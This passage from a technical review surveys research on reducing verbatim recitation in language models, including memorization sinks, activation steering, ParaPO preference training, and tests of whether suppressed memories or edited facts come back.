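Those methods are applied after training, but Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan argue in *Memorization Sinks* that ordinary training has already entangled memorized text with general ability by then. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories that appeared 128 times each. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. Removing neurons after training harmed general prediction more when the memorized text was ordinary prose than when it was random tokens. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods in the DEL test, removed the random strings well but had trouble with the plain stories.

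This fits the view that a model recites prose partly with its general machinery, which helps little with random tokens. For a simplified linear network, Ghosal and colleagues proved that training does not store a memorized passage in separate features. Training favors small weights, so it reuses features that already process similar text. They also suggest that a model partly forgets a passage between repetitions and then relearns it, which gradually spreads the memory through the network.

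Letting repeated passages change only a group of memorization neurons, and all other text change only the remaining general neurons, made the model worse at predicting new stories because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated ones. Removing the memorization neurons then made its predictions even worse, because both groups had been active throughout training and the general neurons had come to depend on the others.

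Memorization sinks avoid both problems. In the small models, 70% of the neurons in each MLP block are active for all text, and the other 30% form a pool of sinks. Each passage has an identification number that determines which 30% of the pool is active for it, so two passages share about 9% of the pool on average. After training, the researchers remove the whole pool. Example-tied dropout works much the same way for images.

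The general neurons learn from every story but cannot rely on any particular sink, since most sinks are off at any moment. Other text also overwrites the sinks less often, so a memory can build up in the sinks instead of spreading into the general neurons.

With the pool removed, the small model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its error on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about two thirds that of a model that had not memorized them, so the shared neurons still held part of the memory. Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in error between repeated and new stories without worsening predictions for the new ones.

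The separation reduced general ability more in smaller models. It also depended on giving each copy of a passage the same number. The method still worked when 10% of the numbers were wrong, but much less well when half were. These training runs were very short for language models, so it is uncertain how well sinks would isolate memories over a full run. They do show that a language model can be trained to keep much of its recitation separate from its general ability, so the entanglement in ordinary models is partly a result of how people train them.

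### Steering a model away from recitation

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it writes, without changing its weights. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, asked Gemma-2-9B-IT for the opening lines of 40 well-known novels. In each of 100 runs, they picked a random feature and pushed the activations of one layer along it with random strength. A feature here is a direction in that layer's activations that another network had identified as meaningful.

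Pushing any of the chosen features strongly in either direction reduced recall. One feature made the model answer in mock Shakespearean English, and another made it write about cats. The pushes also roughly doubled perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, and lowered the quality of paraphrases, especially in an early layer. Since nearly any strong disturbance reduced recall, the experiment shows that recitation is fragile but gives little reason to think it has a separate mechanism.

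Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, steer only at certain positions in the text. They score each token by

ω = log p(token) − log p_ref(token),

where p is the model's probability for the token and p_ref is that of a comparable model with less exposure to the passage. In the newsletter notice, "TIME" should score high, while the easily guessed "Policy" should score near zero. Across twelve combinations of model and data, the top tenth of positions held between 30% and 89% of the total positive score. This supports Huang and colleagues' suggestion that a model memorizes some tokens of a passage and predicts the rest as usual.

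Zhang and colleagues use these scores to build a probe that detects high-scoring positions from the model's activity, and they apply a correction only where the probe responds strongly. This suppressed recitation about as well as strong existing methods and, in several settings, did less harm to other abilities. Without the correction, the model would recite as before.

### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

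Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, reduced recitation by changing a model's weights. They collected 16,000 passages that the model could recite word for word or nearly so, had another model paraphrase them, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrases. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of book excerpts it largely reproduced fell from 15.6% to 1.6%, and the share of web excerpts from 33.4% to 21.6%. Training on randomly chosen passages instead left the book figure at 12.6%, which suggests that the model distinguishes its memorized wording from a paraphrase. The model trained on memorized passages also largely lost the ability to quote famous works on request, with recall dropping from 26.5% to 1.5%.

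To preserve that ability, Chen and colleagues trained another model, Tulu 3 8B, with an instruction that said either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No". With "Copying: No", the model reproduced 7.6% of web excerpts and 10.5% of requested quotations. With "Copying: Yes", the same weights reproduced 16.1% and 27.5%, not far from the original model's 19.9% and 28.0%. The memories must still have been there, as Chen and colleagues conclude, and the training had taught the model when to use them.

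The text that OLMo-2 7B produces after editing with BSN is another sign of suppression. Given the start of a memorized passage, the edited model often just repeats the word "measure", while it continues most other text normally. It evidently still distinguishes memorized passages from other text.

### Testing whether the memory comes back

If a model can recite a passage again without further training on it, the memory was never fully removed. Merullo and colleagues tested this mildly by shifting the position of their prompts. The shift raised the average length of an exact match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens in the model given the curvature edit, and from 4.6 to 9.8 in the one given BSN. These increases are smaller than those Huang and colleagues found for older methods, but both lengths roughly doubled. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memories, and they expect that further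 training could bring some back.

There is good evidence that this happens with other methods. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that regain supposedly forgotten material after training on loosely related or unrelated text, particularly text with similar sentence structure. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), further training made language models recite much more of various books, including books by authors absent from the new training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), a response, accepts that further training can reveal old memories but stresses that researchers must not confuse these with memories of the new data.

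Facts can survive in a similar way. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) follows OLMo 2 1B as it learns new facts and seems to lose old ones. The new training had mostly blocked the old facts rather than erasing them, since removing just the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix kept accuracy on them close to its earlier level. Removing a random direction did not help.

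*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) added specially chosen text before questions to recover facts that an editing method had replaced. The original answer became likely at about the same stage of processing as in the unedited model, so the edit probably left much of the original mechanism intact.

Recovery tests can also mislead, because a model may relearn a passage or guess it from its general knowledge of language. The fairest comparison is with a model that never trained on the passage, and each Hubble pair includes one. If an edited model relearns the passage much faster than its counterpart, the edit left part of the memory behind. Memorization sinks should be tested this way too, since Ghosal and colleagues have not yet checked whether a determined effort could extract the passages from the remaining neurons.
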